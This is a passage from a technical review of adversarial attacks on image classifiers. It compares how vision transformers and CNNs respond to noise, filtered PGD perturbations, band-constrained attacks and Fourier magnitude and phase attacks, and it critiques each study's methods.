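$$x_{\text{noise}}=x_0+\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(\delta)\odot M_f\big).$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\delta$ the random noise, $\mathcal F$ the Fourier transform and $M_f$ a mask that sets everything outside the chosen band to zero. The band was 0.1π wide, a tenth of the range from zero to the highest frequency, π, or roughly 11 cycles in a 224-pixel image. Park and Kim moved the band from low to high frequencies and found that ResNet lost the most accuracy to high-frequency noise, whereas the ViT was robust to high-frequency noise but lost accuracy to low-frequency noise. They took this as support for the view that ViTs attend to shape and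 CNNs to texture.

A similar test by Bai and colleagues seems to contradict Park and Kim. They added single waves of fixed strength to the validation images and found their ordinary ViT-B highly sensitive to the high-frequency ones. The disagreement may arise partly because the two tests define "high" differently. Bai and colleagues tested the central 63 by 63 terms of the spectrum, which reach only about 31 cycles across the image in each direction, out of a possible 112. Their highest frequencies would count as fairly low on Park and Kim's scale. Both results could be correct if a ViT is most sensitive somewhere around 20 or 30 cycles. The tests also used different kinds of noise, single waves for Bai and colleagues and random mixtures for Park and Kim, and the models' training may have differed enough to matter.

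### From clean images to attacks

On clean images, a plain ViT usually makes more use of low frequencies and less use of high ones than a comparable CNN. Benz and colleagues saw this as one reason ViTs were more robust to their pixel attacks, since the features that attackers exploit most easily tend to have high frequencies. By the same reasoning, a ViT should be most vulnerable to attacks confined to low frequencies.

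A model can rely mostly on one frequency band and still be easier to attack in another. Suppose a model scores the correct label by adding the low-frequency content of the image, multiplied by 1, to the high-frequency content, multiplied by 5. Low frequencies are much stronger in natural photographs, so let their content be 100 and that of the high frequencies 4. The low band then contributes 100 to the score and the high band 20. Removing the low frequencies lowers the score far more than removing the high frequencies, and an experimenter would rightly conclude that the model relies mostly on low frequencies. But an attacker who may change the image by one unit lowers the score by 5 in the high band and by only 1 in the low band.

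Noise tests come closer to what an attacker does, because they add a disturbance of known size and leave the image's content in place. But the noise points in a random direction. In a band with $d$ independent components, random noise typically changes a linear model's score by only about $1/\sqrt d$ as much as the worst perturbation of the same size, or about 1/70 as much with 5,000 components. A ViT could therefore resist random noise in a band even if a tiny change in a particular direction within that band would flip the label. Finding that direction requires an attack that searches within the band.

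## Pixel attacks separated by frequency

The simplest way to divide a pixel attack by frequency is to run an ordinary attack on all frequencies and filter the perturbation afterwards, without searching within a band. Shao and colleagues compared ViTs and CNNs this way in 2021. They concluded that ViTs resist high-frequency perturbations better, but their results also show that ViTs are relatively weak against low-frequency ones.

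### Filtering the finished perturbation

PGD first turns the clean image $x_0$ into an attacked image $x_{\text{pgd}}$. Shao and colleagues then take the DCT of the difference between the two, multiply it by a mask $M_f$ of ones and zeros, transform the result back and add it to the clean image:

$$x_{\text{freq}}=x_0+\mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x_{\text{pgd}}-x_0)\odot M_f\big).$$

The low-pass mask keeps a 32 by 32 square of the 224 by 224 DCT coefficients (2.0%), and the high-pass mask keeps a 192 by 192 square (73.5%). A DCT coefficient with index $k$ represents a wave with $k/2$ cycles across the image, so the low band, which ends at index 31, reaches 15.5 cycles in each direction.

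Neither mask includes the other 12,288 coefficients, almost a quarter of the total, so the low-pass and high-pass results don't add up to the whole attack. The two squares presumably fill opposite corners of the spectrum, because 32 and 192 add up to 224. The missing coefficients would then represent patterns that vary slowly in one direction and quickly in the other, like fine horizontal or vertical stripes.

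Shao and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the accuracy after the attack, in per cent. The radius is the L-infinity limit on the perturbation, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, so 0.01 is about 2.5 grey levels out of 255.

| Model | Type | Clean images | Low frequencies only, radius 0.01 | High frequencies only, radius 0.01 | Low frequencies only, radius 0.1 |
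|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | plain ViT | 77.6 | 59.8 | 40.4 | 56.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | plain ViT | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 | 49.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | plain ViT | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 | 42.0 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | ViT behind a ResNet | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 | 75.1 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | token-to-token ViT | 80.1 | 75.8 | 3.1 | 74.3 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | token-to-token ViT | 82.2 | 77.7 | 8.2 | 74.4 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | patches, no self-attention | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 | 59.8 |
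| ConvNeXt-S | CNN | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 | 74.3 |
| ResNet50-swsl | CNN, extra training data | 81.2 | 71.6 | 2.2 | 72.5 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | CNN | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 | 61.5 |

When the perturbation contained only high frequencies, ViT-B/16 still classified 33.4% of the images correctly and ResNet50-32x4d 3.3%. No model other than the three plain ViTs scored above 8.2%. The unfiltered perturbation reduced both ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d to less than 1%. The high-frequency part alone was therefore almost enough to defeat the ResNet, while the ViT misclassified about a third of the images only when other frequencies were also present.

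With only the low frequencies left, ViT-B/16 kept 55.8% accuracy, 19.9 points below its accuracy on clean images, and ResNet50-32x4d kept 59.0%, a loss of 18.6 points. The two losses are effectively tied, because an accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 images is uncertain by about three points either way. Other CNNs lost much less. ConvNeXt-S, for example, which borrows several design choices from transformers, lost only 6.3 points, while ViT-L/16 lost 29.0.

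The contrast is sharper at radius 0.1, where the plain ViTs lost between 21 and 37 points to the low frequencies and every other model lost between 6 and 16. In this experiment, the plain ViTs were the most resistant models to the high-frequency part of a perturbation and the least resistant to the low-frequency part.

Training explains some of the differences. The two ResNets are of similar size, but ResNet50-swsl was also trained on 940 million photographs with hashtags. Under low-frequency attacks at radius 0.01, it lost 9.6 points, while ResNet50-32x4d lost 18.6. The gap between these two CNNs is about as large as the gap between ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-swsl.

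### The part before the transformer layers

The hybrids help locate the cause. ViT-B/16-Res makes its tokens from a ResNet's feature map instead of from raw patches. The T2T-ViTs merge neighbouring tokens in several steps before the transformer layers, which helps them pick up local structure such as edges. All three models use self-attention, yet they behaved like CNNs. At radius 0.01, they lost only 4 to 5 points to low-frequency attacks and 74 to 77 points to high-frequency ones.

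ViT-B/16-Res is the most informative of them because it shares its pre-training dataset, ImageNet-21K, and its 12-layer transformer design with ViT-B/16. Putting a ResNet in front raised accuracy under low-frequency perturbations from 55.8% to 79.0% and lowered it under high-frequency perturbations from 33.4% to 7.3%. If ViTs resisted high-frequency perturbations because of smoothing by self-attention, the hybrid should have kept more of that resistance. The result fits better with the idea that robustness depends heavily on how a model turns pixels into tokens, a step the low-pass theorem doesn't cover.

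The result for MLP-Mixer suggests the opposite. This model has patches but no self-attention, and it kept only 6.7% under high-frequency perturbations. However, its training data also differed from that of the plain ViTs, as it did in the experiments on clean images.

Shao and colleagues also report that T2T-ViT-24 resists high-frequency attacks better than T2T-ViT-14, by 8.7 points at radius 0.001, and attribute the difference to the larger model's ten additional transformer layers. That model also has wider layers and almost three times as many parameters, so the number of layers may not be the reason.

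Their explanation is that convolutions and token-to-token steps learn edges and lines, which have high frequencies and are easy to disturb. As support, they show feature maps from the first block of several networks, where edges are obvious in the ResNets and hard to see in ViT-B/16. This is weak support because the networks received pictures of different sizes. To make all the feature maps the same size, they enlarged the pictures to 1,792 pixels for the ViTs but used 224 pixels for the CNNs. In a picture enlarged eight times, a 16-pixel patch covers only two of the original pixels in each direction, and a sharp edge becomes a gentle slope. The ViT may therefore have shown few edges because the enlarged picture had few sharp ones.

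### How much of the attack each band keeps

The filter comes after the optimisation, so the columns of the table are hard to compare. If PGD spread its perturbation evenly over all coefficients, the low-pass mask would keep 1/49 of the squared error and the high-pass mask 36/49. The root-mean-square perturbation would then be one seventh of its original size after the low-pass mask and six sevenths after the high-pass mask. At radius 0.01, this gives a PSNR of about 57 dB for the low-frequency perturbation and 41 dB for the high-frequency one. Because the low-frequency perturbation would be one sixth the size of the high-frequency one, it could do less damage even if the model were more sensitive to low frequencies.

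Real attacks spread their perturbations unevenly across frequency bands, and the share in each band differs from model to model. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that PGD perturbations for a normally trained model are more concentrated at high frequencies, but that removing high frequencies from the input does not make the model robust. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) explains why this pattern does not hold for every model. PGD follows the gradient, so the spectrum of its perturbations closely matches the model's sensitivity to each frequency, which varies with the dataset, training method and architecture.

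*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports the frequency spectrum of PGD perturbations for a normally trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. These perturbations had less high-frequency content than those for a normally trained model on CIFAR-10, and more mid-frequency content than those for an adversarially trained ViT-B/16. A high-pass filter probably removes more of an attack on a normally trained ViT than of an attack on a CNN.

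A linear model shows how this can mislead. Suppose its score falls by 3 for each unit of change in the low band and by 4 for each unit in the high band, and the attacker has an L2 limit of 1. The best attack divides the change in proportion to these sensitivities, with 0.6 in the low band and 0.8 in the high band, and lowers the score by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. After a high-pass filter removes the low-band change, the attack lowers the score by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

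Suppose another model is just as sensitive at high frequencies but has a low-frequency sensitivity of 7.5. The best attack puts 0.88 into the low band and 0.47 into the high band, so the filtered attack does damage of 0.47 × 4, or about 1.9. This model looks more robust at high frequencies than the other one only because it is weaker at low frequencies. An attack that used the whole limit in the high band would lower both models' scores by 4. This effect could explain some of the plain ViTs' resistance to high frequencies, since they also lose the most at low frequencies.

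The results at larger radii show that the filtered perturbations were far from the strongest possible. When the radius increased from 0.01 to 0.1, the accuracy of ResNet50-32x4d under the low-frequency part rose from 59.0% to 61.5%. An attacker with a larger limit can always reuse the smaller perturbation, so an attack optimised for the low band couldn't become weaker. PGD optimises all frequencies together, so the low-frequency part doesn't have to fool the model on its own if the high frequencies already do. The low-frequency accuracies in the table are therefore upper estimates of the accuracy under a real low-frequency attack.

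### Filtering the whole attacked image

Chen and colleagues passed whole attacked images, not just the perturbations, through a circular low-pass filter. They gradually widened the filter and compared accuracy with that on clean images filtered in the same way. On CIFAR-10, they used PGD with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255 to attack four CNNs (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet) and three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B). They repeated the test on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with FGSM, C&W and AutoAttack.

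For the CNNs, accuracy on attacked images first rose as the filter let more frequencies through, peaked at around 40%, and then fell to zero. At the narrowest settings, accuracy was nearly the same on attacked and clean images, so the low-frequency part of the perturbation had almost no effect. For the transformers, the accuracy gap between clean and attacked images was already 10 to 20 points at low frequencies and widened quickly as the filter let more through. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on the other datasets and with the other attacks. They conclude from this difference that attacks do their damage at lower frequencies in transformers than in CNNs.

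Widening the filter restores detail that the model needs but also lets in more of the perturbation. Accuracy under attack rises while the first effect is stronger and falls once the second is, so the peak at 40% does not mark a frequency at which CNNs are robust. The gap between the clean and attacked curves is a more useful measure, but it still describes the effect of a perturbation on a blurred image.

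In another test, which they report only for ResNet-18, Chen and colleagues avoided the blur by combining the frequencies inside the circle from the attacked image with the frequencies outside it from the clean image. As the circle grew, accuracy fell gradually from its clean value to its value under the full attack. Most of the drop came from the middle and high frequencies, but on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 it came from lower frequencies. They also tried the reverse, with the clean frequencies inside the circle.

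This swap looks like a new method, but it is a filtered attack. Write $L_B$ for the circular mask, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\mathcal F$ for the Fourier transform. The spectrum of the merged image is

$$L_B\,\mathcal F(x+\delta)+(1-L_B)\,\mathcal F(x)=\mathcal F(x)+L_B\,\mathcal F(\delta),$$

which is the clean image plus a low-pass filtered perturbation. Apart from the transform and the shape of the mask, it is the formula that Shao and colleagues used. It therefore has the same weakness, because the amount of perturbation in each band is whatever PGD happened to leave there.

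### Small images and the frequency scale

A further problem with the transformer results is that Chen and colleagues do not say how they handled the small size of CIFAR images. The images are 32 pixels wide, so a ViT-B/16 would cut each one into only four patches. Researchers usually avoid this by enlarging the images, as they did when they first adapted ViTs to CIFAR-10, or by shrinking the patches. Shao and colleagues used smaller patches in their CIFAR-10 experiment to keep the attack radius comparable with that of the CNNs.

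Whether the images are enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels could move every curve, because Chen and colleagues plot their results against the width of the filter as a fraction of the image size. Enlarging adds no detail, so everything in the original picture stays at or below 16 cycles, but the scale then runs to 112 cycles. A filter set to one seventh of the scale would let through the whole original picture on an enlarged image, but would stop at about 2 cycles on a 32-pixel image.

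If the attack and the filter worked on images already enlarged for the transformers, the transformer curves would be squeezed towards the low end, and damage would appear at "low" frequencies whatever the architecture. If they worked on the 32-pixel images and the model enlarged them afterwards, the scales would match and the comparison with CNNs would be fair. Without knowing which order was used, we can treat the gap of 10 to 20 points only as suggestive. It agrees with the low-frequency weakness of the plain ViTs on ImageNet, where Shao and colleagues used the same 224-pixel scale for ViTs and CNNs.

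Even with matching scales, the low band on ImageNet would cover roughly the entire range that a CIFAR image can hold.

### Searching within a band

A band-constrained attack removes the main defect of filtering, because the attacker looks for the best perturbation among those that contain only the chosen frequencies. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, did this by making the DCT coefficients the unknowns. They kept the lowest coefficients in each colour channel as free variables $v$ and fixed all others at zero, so that the perturbation is $\delta=\mathrm{IDCT}(v)$. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the free coefficients:

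$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v}=\Big[\mathrm{DCT}\Big(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta}\Big)\Big]_{\text{low}},$$

where $\ell$ is the attacker's loss. In practice, the attacker computes the usual gradient for the pixels, takes its DCT, throws away the high-frequency entries and makes the next step with the rest.

Guo and colleagues ran the C&W attack in this form on ImageNet photographs. With 28 by 28 coefficients per channel, or 2,352 free numbers instead of 150,528, the attack still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared error was 2.5 times as high, which lowers PSNR by about 4 dB. With 14 by 14 coefficients it succeeded on 95.5% of the images, and with 7 by 7 on 56%. They were mainly interested in attackers who can only query a model, who needed two to four times fewer queries with a smaller search space.

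Guo and colleagues' attack on CNNs qualifies the view that CNNs are safe at low frequencies. When Shao and colleagues kept only the lowest 32 by 32 coefficients of a PGD perturbation, ResNet50-32x4d retained 59.0% accuracy. Guo and colleagues searched a smaller band, and their attack succeeded on every image. The two tests differ because Guo and colleagues used C&W, which has no fixed limit on perturbation size. But its average error was only about 0.008 for pixel values between 0 and 1. This is less than the 0.01 that PGD could use at every pixel, but about six times what a low-pass filter would leave of a perturbation spread evenly across frequencies.

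Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, asked whether such attacks work because the frequencies are low or merely because the search space is small. They masked the DCT of the perturbation during the optimisation as well as after it, using

$$\nabla_\delta L\big(\theta,x+\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta),y\big)$$

as the gradient, where $\mathrm{FreqMask}$ takes the DCT, applies the mask and transforms back. They compared masks for low, middle and high frequencies with masks that kept randomly chosen coefficients. The middle-frequency and random masks kept as many coefficients as the low-frequency one, for example 128 by 128 out of 299 by 299, or 18.3%. On 1,000 images, with a limit of 16/255 for untargeted attacks, the low-frequency mask beat all the others. The size of the search space therefore can't be the explanation.

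On NASNet, a normally trained CNN, the low-frequency attack also did better than attacks using the other masks, but worse than the unconstrained attack. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* cites this as evidence that ordinary ImageNet models are less vulnerable at low frequencies. The two descriptions are compatible because restricting the attack to low frequencies weakens it, but under this limit the other masks weaken it more. The filtered attacks gave the opposite order of effectiveness for every CNN.

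Sharma and colleagues also tested the winning defence from a 2017 competition, a denoiser in front of an adversarially trained model. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often with the denoiser as without it. This result is relevant to Chen and colleagues' proposal to filter out middle and high frequencies to make CNNs less vulnerable. They base the proposal on the 40% peak, which comes from attacks computed without the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can restrict the search to the frequencies it lets through.

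Sharma and colleagues add that their findings did not carry over to CIFAR-10, because its 32×32-pixel images contain too narrow a range of frequencies. The same limitation may affect Chen and colleagues' experiments.

### What counts as an equal attack

The order of the bands also depends on how one measures perturbation size. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) objects that Guo and colleagues, like Sharma and colleagues, limited the change in pixel space, where a low-frequency perturbation can stay within a small limit and still be easy to see. Sharma and colleagues themselves found their low-frequency perturbations visible at 16/255.

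If the limit applies to the Fourier terms instead, the order can change. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) caps the magnitude of every Fourier term of the perturbation and reports that high-frequency attacks then succeeded with smaller perturbations than low-frequency ones. This cap favors high frequencies, because a band with more terms can carry more total error and there are many more high-frequency terms than low-frequency ones. Comparing bands at equal PSNR would remove this advantage, but the perturbations would still differ in visibility.

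Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, describe a more general mismatch. Most frequency attacks based on PGD, they write, compute the gradient

$$g=\nabla_\delta L\big(D^{-1}\mathrm{mask}(D(x+\delta)),y\big),$$

where $D$ is the frequency transform, and then project the perturbation onto an ordinary pixel limit that takes no account of $D$. The result is not guaranteed to be the strongest attack with the chosen frequencies. With an L-infinity limit the two steps can even undo each other's work, because clipping the peaks of a slow wave flattens them, and a flattened wave contains higher frequencies.

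Kouni and colleagues replace the pixel limit with one derived from a transform with overlapping, localised waves. They report high success rates on CNNs and transformers, but they don't attack low and high frequencies separately, so their results don't show which band a ViT is weakest in.

One recent experiment did constrain PGD to separate bands on a transformer-based system. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. After every step they projected the perturbation into the chosen band and then clipped it to 8/255. On 400 questions the success rates were:

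| Frequencies allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 81.25% |
| Low only | 79.00% |
| High only | 82.25% |

With 400 questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Wani and colleagues conclude that the model is vulnerable across the spectrum, and the result does rule out strong protection in either band at this limit. It does little to show which band is weaker, because 8/255 is a large enough limit that the attack changed about 95% of the answers in all three cases. Random noise changed about half of them in the same study, so this model was also unusually easy to disturb.

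The study also has no CNN for comparison. A test of whether ViTs and CNNs are vulnerable at different frequencies would have to lower the limit until the attacks begin to fail, match the bands by PSNR, and compare a ViT and a CNN trained on the same images.

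## Attacks that change magnitude and phase directly

Filtered and band-constrained attacks limit a perturbation to certain frequencies, but they still add it to the pixels. Kim and colleagues instead changed the waves that make up the image, making them stronger or weaker (magnitude) or shifting them sideways (phase). They wanted an attack that could work anywhere in the spectrum, not necessarily a stronger one. An earlier version of their work, Kim and Lee (2022), *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers against Spatial and Spectral Attacks*, includes results for a CNN that the published version leaves out, and these complicate the conclusion.

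### From the spectrum to the attacked image

Write $M$ for the magnitudes of an image's Fourier terms and $\phi$ for their phases. The attack multiplies every magnitude by a factor $\delta_{\text{mag}}$, adds an angle $\delta_{\text{phase}}$ to every phase, transforms back and adds a pixel perturbation $\delta_{\text{pixel}}$:

$$M'=\max(0,\;\delta_{\text{mag}}\otimes M),\qquad \phi'=\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}},$$

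$$X'=\mathrm{clip}_{0,1}\Big(\mathcal F^{-1}\big\{M'e^{j\phi'}\big\}+\delta_{\text{pixel}}\Big).$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies term by term, and the clip keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The maximum replaces negative magnitudes with zero, because a negative magnitude would be equivalent to a phase shift of π. Factors of 1 and angles of 0 leave the image unchanged. A magnitude attack changes only the factors, a phase attack only the angles, and a pixel attack only $\delta_{\text{pixel}}$.

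Kim and colleagues also tried adding to the magnitudes instead of multiplying them, but the optimisation went badly because magnitudes span a wide range. But multiplying can't change a magnitude of zero, so the magnitude attack can't introduce a pattern that the photograph lacks, and neither can a phase attack.

The attack must also respect the pairing of Fourier terms, or the pixels become complex numbers. Kim and colleagues write that they keep both perturbations symmetric. For the phases this has to mean equal size and opposite sign:

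$$\delta_{\text{mag}}(-u,-v)=\delta_{\text{mag}}(u,v),\qquad \delta_{\text{phase}}(-u,-v)=-\delta_{\text{phase}}(u,v).$$

To see why, write a single wave of amplitude $a$ as the sum of its two paired terms, with $\theta$ for the position along the wave:

$$\tfrac a2 e^{j(\theta+\phi)}+\tfrac a2 e^{-j(\theta+\phi)}=a\cos(\theta+\phi).$$

Adding $\delta$ to one phase and subtracting it from the other gives $a\cos(\theta+\phi+\delta)$, the same wave shifted sideways. Adding $\delta$ to both gives $e^{j\delta}a\cos(\theta+\phi)$, which is complex. A program that kept only the real part would produce $a\cos\delta\cos(\theta+\phi)$, which lowers the wave's contrast without moving it, so the intended phase attack would change the magnitude instead. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) adopts the same formulation and also calls both perturbations symmetric, so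 anyone reimplementing the attack should check the sign.

In each colour channel of a 224×224 image, four Fourier terms are their own conjugate partners, so their phases can only be 0 or π. The other terms form conjugate pairs with one free phase each, which gives the attack 25,086 phases to vary continuously, just under half the number of pixel values (50,176).

To find the perturbation, Kim and colleagues minimise

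$$\text{Loss}=\lambda\cdot L_2(X',X)-\mathrm{CE}(f(X'),y),$$

where CE is the classifier $f$'s cross-entropy loss for the correct label $y$. The earlier version uses the mean squared error as the distance. A large $\lambda$ keeps the attacked image close to the original and a small one favours damage. They ran every attack with eight values of $\lambda$: 1, 10³, 5×10³, 10⁴, 5×10⁴, 10⁵, 5×10⁵ and 10⁶. The optimiser was Adam, which adjusts the step for each variable to the recent size of its gradient, with a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁶. It stopped after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the loss had not improved for five steps in a row.

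No term in this loss directly limits the phase angles, so an attack can shift a wave by half a cycle with little penalty if the wave is weak enough. *PhaseAT* (2026), a training method for medical images, instead caps the angle directly, regardless of the effect on the pixels.

### What a phase shift does to the pixels

Shifting a wave of amplitude $a$ by $\delta$ radians changes the pixels by

$$a\cos(\theta+\delta)-a\cos\theta=-2a\sin\frac{\delta}{2}\,\sin\left(\theta+\frac{\delta}{2}\right),$$

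which is another wave of the same frequency, with amplitude $2a\sin(\delta/2)$. A shift of 0.1 radians, a little under six degrees, therefore changes a wave of amplitude 10 by about 1.0 and a wave of amplitude 0.5 by about 0.05. The largest possible change is $2a$, when the wave turns through π and its bright and dark stripes swap places. The weaker wave has to turn that far to change the pixels as much as the stronger one does with its six degrees. Magnitudes behave similarly: raising both waves by 10% changes them by 1.0 and 0.05.

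Natural images are strongest at low frequencies, and *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes the decline towards high frequencies as a power law. Shifting all phases by equal angles therefore produces mostly low-frequency distortion. As a rough estimate, if amplitude is inversely proportional to frequency, each doubling of frequency contributes the same squared error, because the number of waves at each frequency grows in proportion to the frequency. Between 1 and 112 cycles across the image, half of the squared error would then lie below about 11 cycles, compared with only about 1% for random pixel noise.

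The optimiser has the same bias, even though a given squared error adds the same amount to the loss at every frequency. Turning a strong wave has more effect on the pixels, so the gradient for its angle is larger in proportion to $a$. Plain gradient descent would turn strong waves further, and each degree of turn would also move the pixels further, so the change in the pixels would grow with $a^2$. Adam makes the steps for different variables roughly equal, which removes one factor of $a$ but leaves the other. Later steps can correct the imbalance if the model responds more to high frequencies, but the search still starts with a bias towards low frequencies. Low-frequency distortion in an attack on a ViT would therefore not by itself show that the ViT is weak at those frequencies.

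### Which attack works best on which model

Kim and colleagues tested pretrained models on the 2017 competition photographs that Benz and colleagues had used. Their CNNs were ResNet50 and ResNet152, trained on ordinary ImageNet. The transformers were ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16, DeiT-S and Swin-B, which had been pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K. They also included a ViT-B trained only on ordinary ImageNet and a DeiT-S trained without a teacher model. For every model and attack, they plotted the success rate against the PSNR of the attacked images.

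All the attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time when they could distort the image enough. With smaller distortions, the pixel attack was the strongest on both ResNets, and the phase attack was the strongest on the ViTs and Swin-B. The pixel attack was also the strongest on DeiT-S, probably because that model had learned from a CNN teacher. The phase attack was usually stronger than the magnitude attack.

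Comparing models under the same attack shows a similar pattern. Where attack success rates were fairly high, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets under the pixel attack but more vulnerable under the magnitude and phase attacks.

The reversal disappears at very small distortions. Above about 45 to 50 dB, where success rates were low, the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets to magnitude and phase attacks, while the ResNets became more vulnerable than all the transformers to the pixel attack. At 45 dB, the root-mean-square error is about 1.4 grey levels out of 255. Someone who tested only distortions this small would conclude that the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets under every attack.

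Kim and colleagues found similar trends with the three perceptual measures in the supplement. MS-SSIM compares the structure of two images at several scales. MDSI had done well in an earlier comparison of quality measures, and LPIPS compares the features that a pre-trained classification network extracts from the two images. The agreement makes it unlikely that the reversal occurred because PSNR treats all frequencies alike, though none of the measures replaces a test with human viewers. LPIPS usually takes its features from a CNN, so a perturbation that disturbs CNNs may count as a larger change than one that disturbs only ViTs.

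### Where the distortion lies

Kim and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the difference between the attacked and original images and divided the spectrum into regions, from low to high frequencies, to find out which frequencies the phase attack had changed. The distortion was mainly in the high-frequency regions for ResNet50 and in the low-frequency regions for ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-S. This pattern appeared both in the single example they show and in the averages over all images.

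The ResNet50 result is the best available test of whether the method itself causes the low-frequency distortion seen on ViT-B. The attack used the same photographs, loss and optimiser on both models, and the strong low-frequency waves were the easiest to use in both cases. On ResNet50 it still ended up at high frequencies, where it had to shift the phase of weak waves by large angles. A built-in preference for low frequencies therefore can't explain the difference between the two models, though it may exaggerate how low the distortion on ViT-B lies.

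The difference may also be smaller than "mainly" suggests. The averaged plots show the proportion of the distortion in each of about ten regions, so an even spread would put roughly 0.10 in each. The highest mark on the vertical scale is 0.10 for ResNet50 and 0.12 for ViT-B. If the proportions add up to one, no region holds much more than an even share, and the distortion leans toward opposite ends of the frequency range for the two models rather than falling in separate bands.

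BiT, the CNN missing from the published version, doesn't follow the pattern. Kim and Lee found that this very wide, 152-layer ResNet was the most vulnerable of all their models to magnitude and phase attacks. The phase attack's distortion was extremely concentrated at low frequencies on BiT, more so than on the transformers, and Kim and Lee attribute BiT's vulnerability to this. If they are right, weakness to low-frequency phase changes is not specific to self-attention, and comparing ViTs with two ordinary ResNets overstates the role of architecture.

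Image size may also explain part of the BiT result. Kim and Lee enlarged the photographs from 299 pixels wide to 480 for BiT. Enlarging adds no detail, so the photographs still held frequencies only up to about 149 cycles per image width, on a scale that now ran to 240. A phase attack can only shift waves that are already in the image, so it had almost nothing to shift in the top third of the scale. This would push the measured distortion towards the low-frequency regions whatever the model's weaknesses, but it doesn't explain why the attack succeeded so often.

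### Phase attacks within one band

Kim and colleagues then restricted the phase attack to either a low band (regions 1 and 2) or a high band (region 10) of the spectrum. They ran both versions on ResNet50 and ViT-B and plotted attack success against PSNR as before, so the bands can be compared at equal squared error. Experiments that filter a finished perturbation do not control for squared error in this way.

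On ViT-B, the unrestricted attack was the strongest, followed by the low-band attack and then the high-band attack. Kim and colleagues attribute the unrestricted attack's advantage to its distortion, which covered low and intermediate frequencies. A low band of two regions would exclude part of that range. On ResNet50, however, the high-band attack worked better than the unrestricted one.

This agrees with the low-frequency weakness of plain ViTs that Shao and colleagues found with filtered attacks, and here the optimiser searched within the band. However, the models differ in training data as well as architecture, since only ViT-B was trained on ImageNet-21K. Phase attacks are also limited in the high band because the waves there are weak. If all the waves in that band together have a root-mean-square strength of one grey level, shifting every one by π changes the image by two grey levels,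 a PSNR of about 42 dB, and reducing $\lambda$ can't make the change any larger. A band-constrained pixel attack doesn't have this limit because it can add new waves. The limit can't fully explain the ViT-B result, though, because changing the phases of the same weak waves was enough to fool ResNet50.

The ResNet50 result is also odd because an unrestricted attack can use any perturbation available to a high-band attack, so it can only do worse if the optimiser fails to find an equally harmful one. The published version attributes the result to ResNet50's vulnerability at high frequencies. The earlier version adds the step missing from that explanation, that the restriction makes harmful perturbations easier to find.

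### Why the pixel attack falls behind

The same reasoning applies to the main result. The pixel attack can produce any image that a phase attack can, because $\delta_{\text{pixel}}$ can take any value, and the loss depends only on the finished image. For any model and any $\lambda$, the best possible pixel attack is therefore at least as good as the best possible phase attack. When the phase attack does better on ViT-B, the pixel attack must have failed to find its best perturbation.

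Changing magnitude and phase together was about as effective as a single kind of change on ResNets and less effective on transformers. Changing magnitude, phase and pixels together brought no improvement over the pixel attack on any model. In principle, a combined attack could match the strongest of its parts, because the optimiser could leave the unhelpful perturbations at their neutral values. Kim and colleagues suggest that the larger number of variables makes the optimisation harder. If so, the phase attack may work well on ViTs partly because it has half as many variables as the pixel attack.

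The learning rate probably contributes too. Adam's first step changes each variable by about the learning rate, here 0.005. In the pixel attack, every pixel changes by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 46 dB. In the phase attack, the phase of every wave changes by about 0.005 radians. If the photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, this changes the image by only 0.00125, or about 58 dB. With the mean squared error as the distance and $\lambda=10^6$, the first step adds 25 to the loss in the pixel attack and about 1.6 in the phase attack. Later steps can undo the excess, but stopping after five steps without improvement leaves little time for this. The same learning rate therefore makes the search much finer in the phase attack than in the pixel attack. Kim and colleagues do not report trying other learning rates.

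Their test of a standard C&W attack, which also perturbs pixels, confirms that better pixel perturbations exist. On their plot, C&W succeeded on roughly 65% to 100% of the images at about 57 to 75 dB, well above the 45 to 50 dB at which their own attacks had become weak. C&W's usual loss stops improving once the label is wrong, whereas minimising the negative cross-entropy keeps adding distortion to images that already fool the model. The ResNets were again more vulnerable overall than the transformers under C&W.

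The experiments therefore support the claim that ViTs are vulnerable to perturbations at low and intermediate frequencies that a weak pixel attack tends to miss and a phase attack of similar effort finds. Testing ViTs with only such a pixel attack makes them look more robust than they are. The experiments do not show that ViTs are more fragile than CNNs in the frequency domain. Ranking the architectures would require testing each model with the best attack against it, at the same PSNR, and the C&W result suggests that the ranking would not reverse for these models.

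### Removing and swapping frequency content

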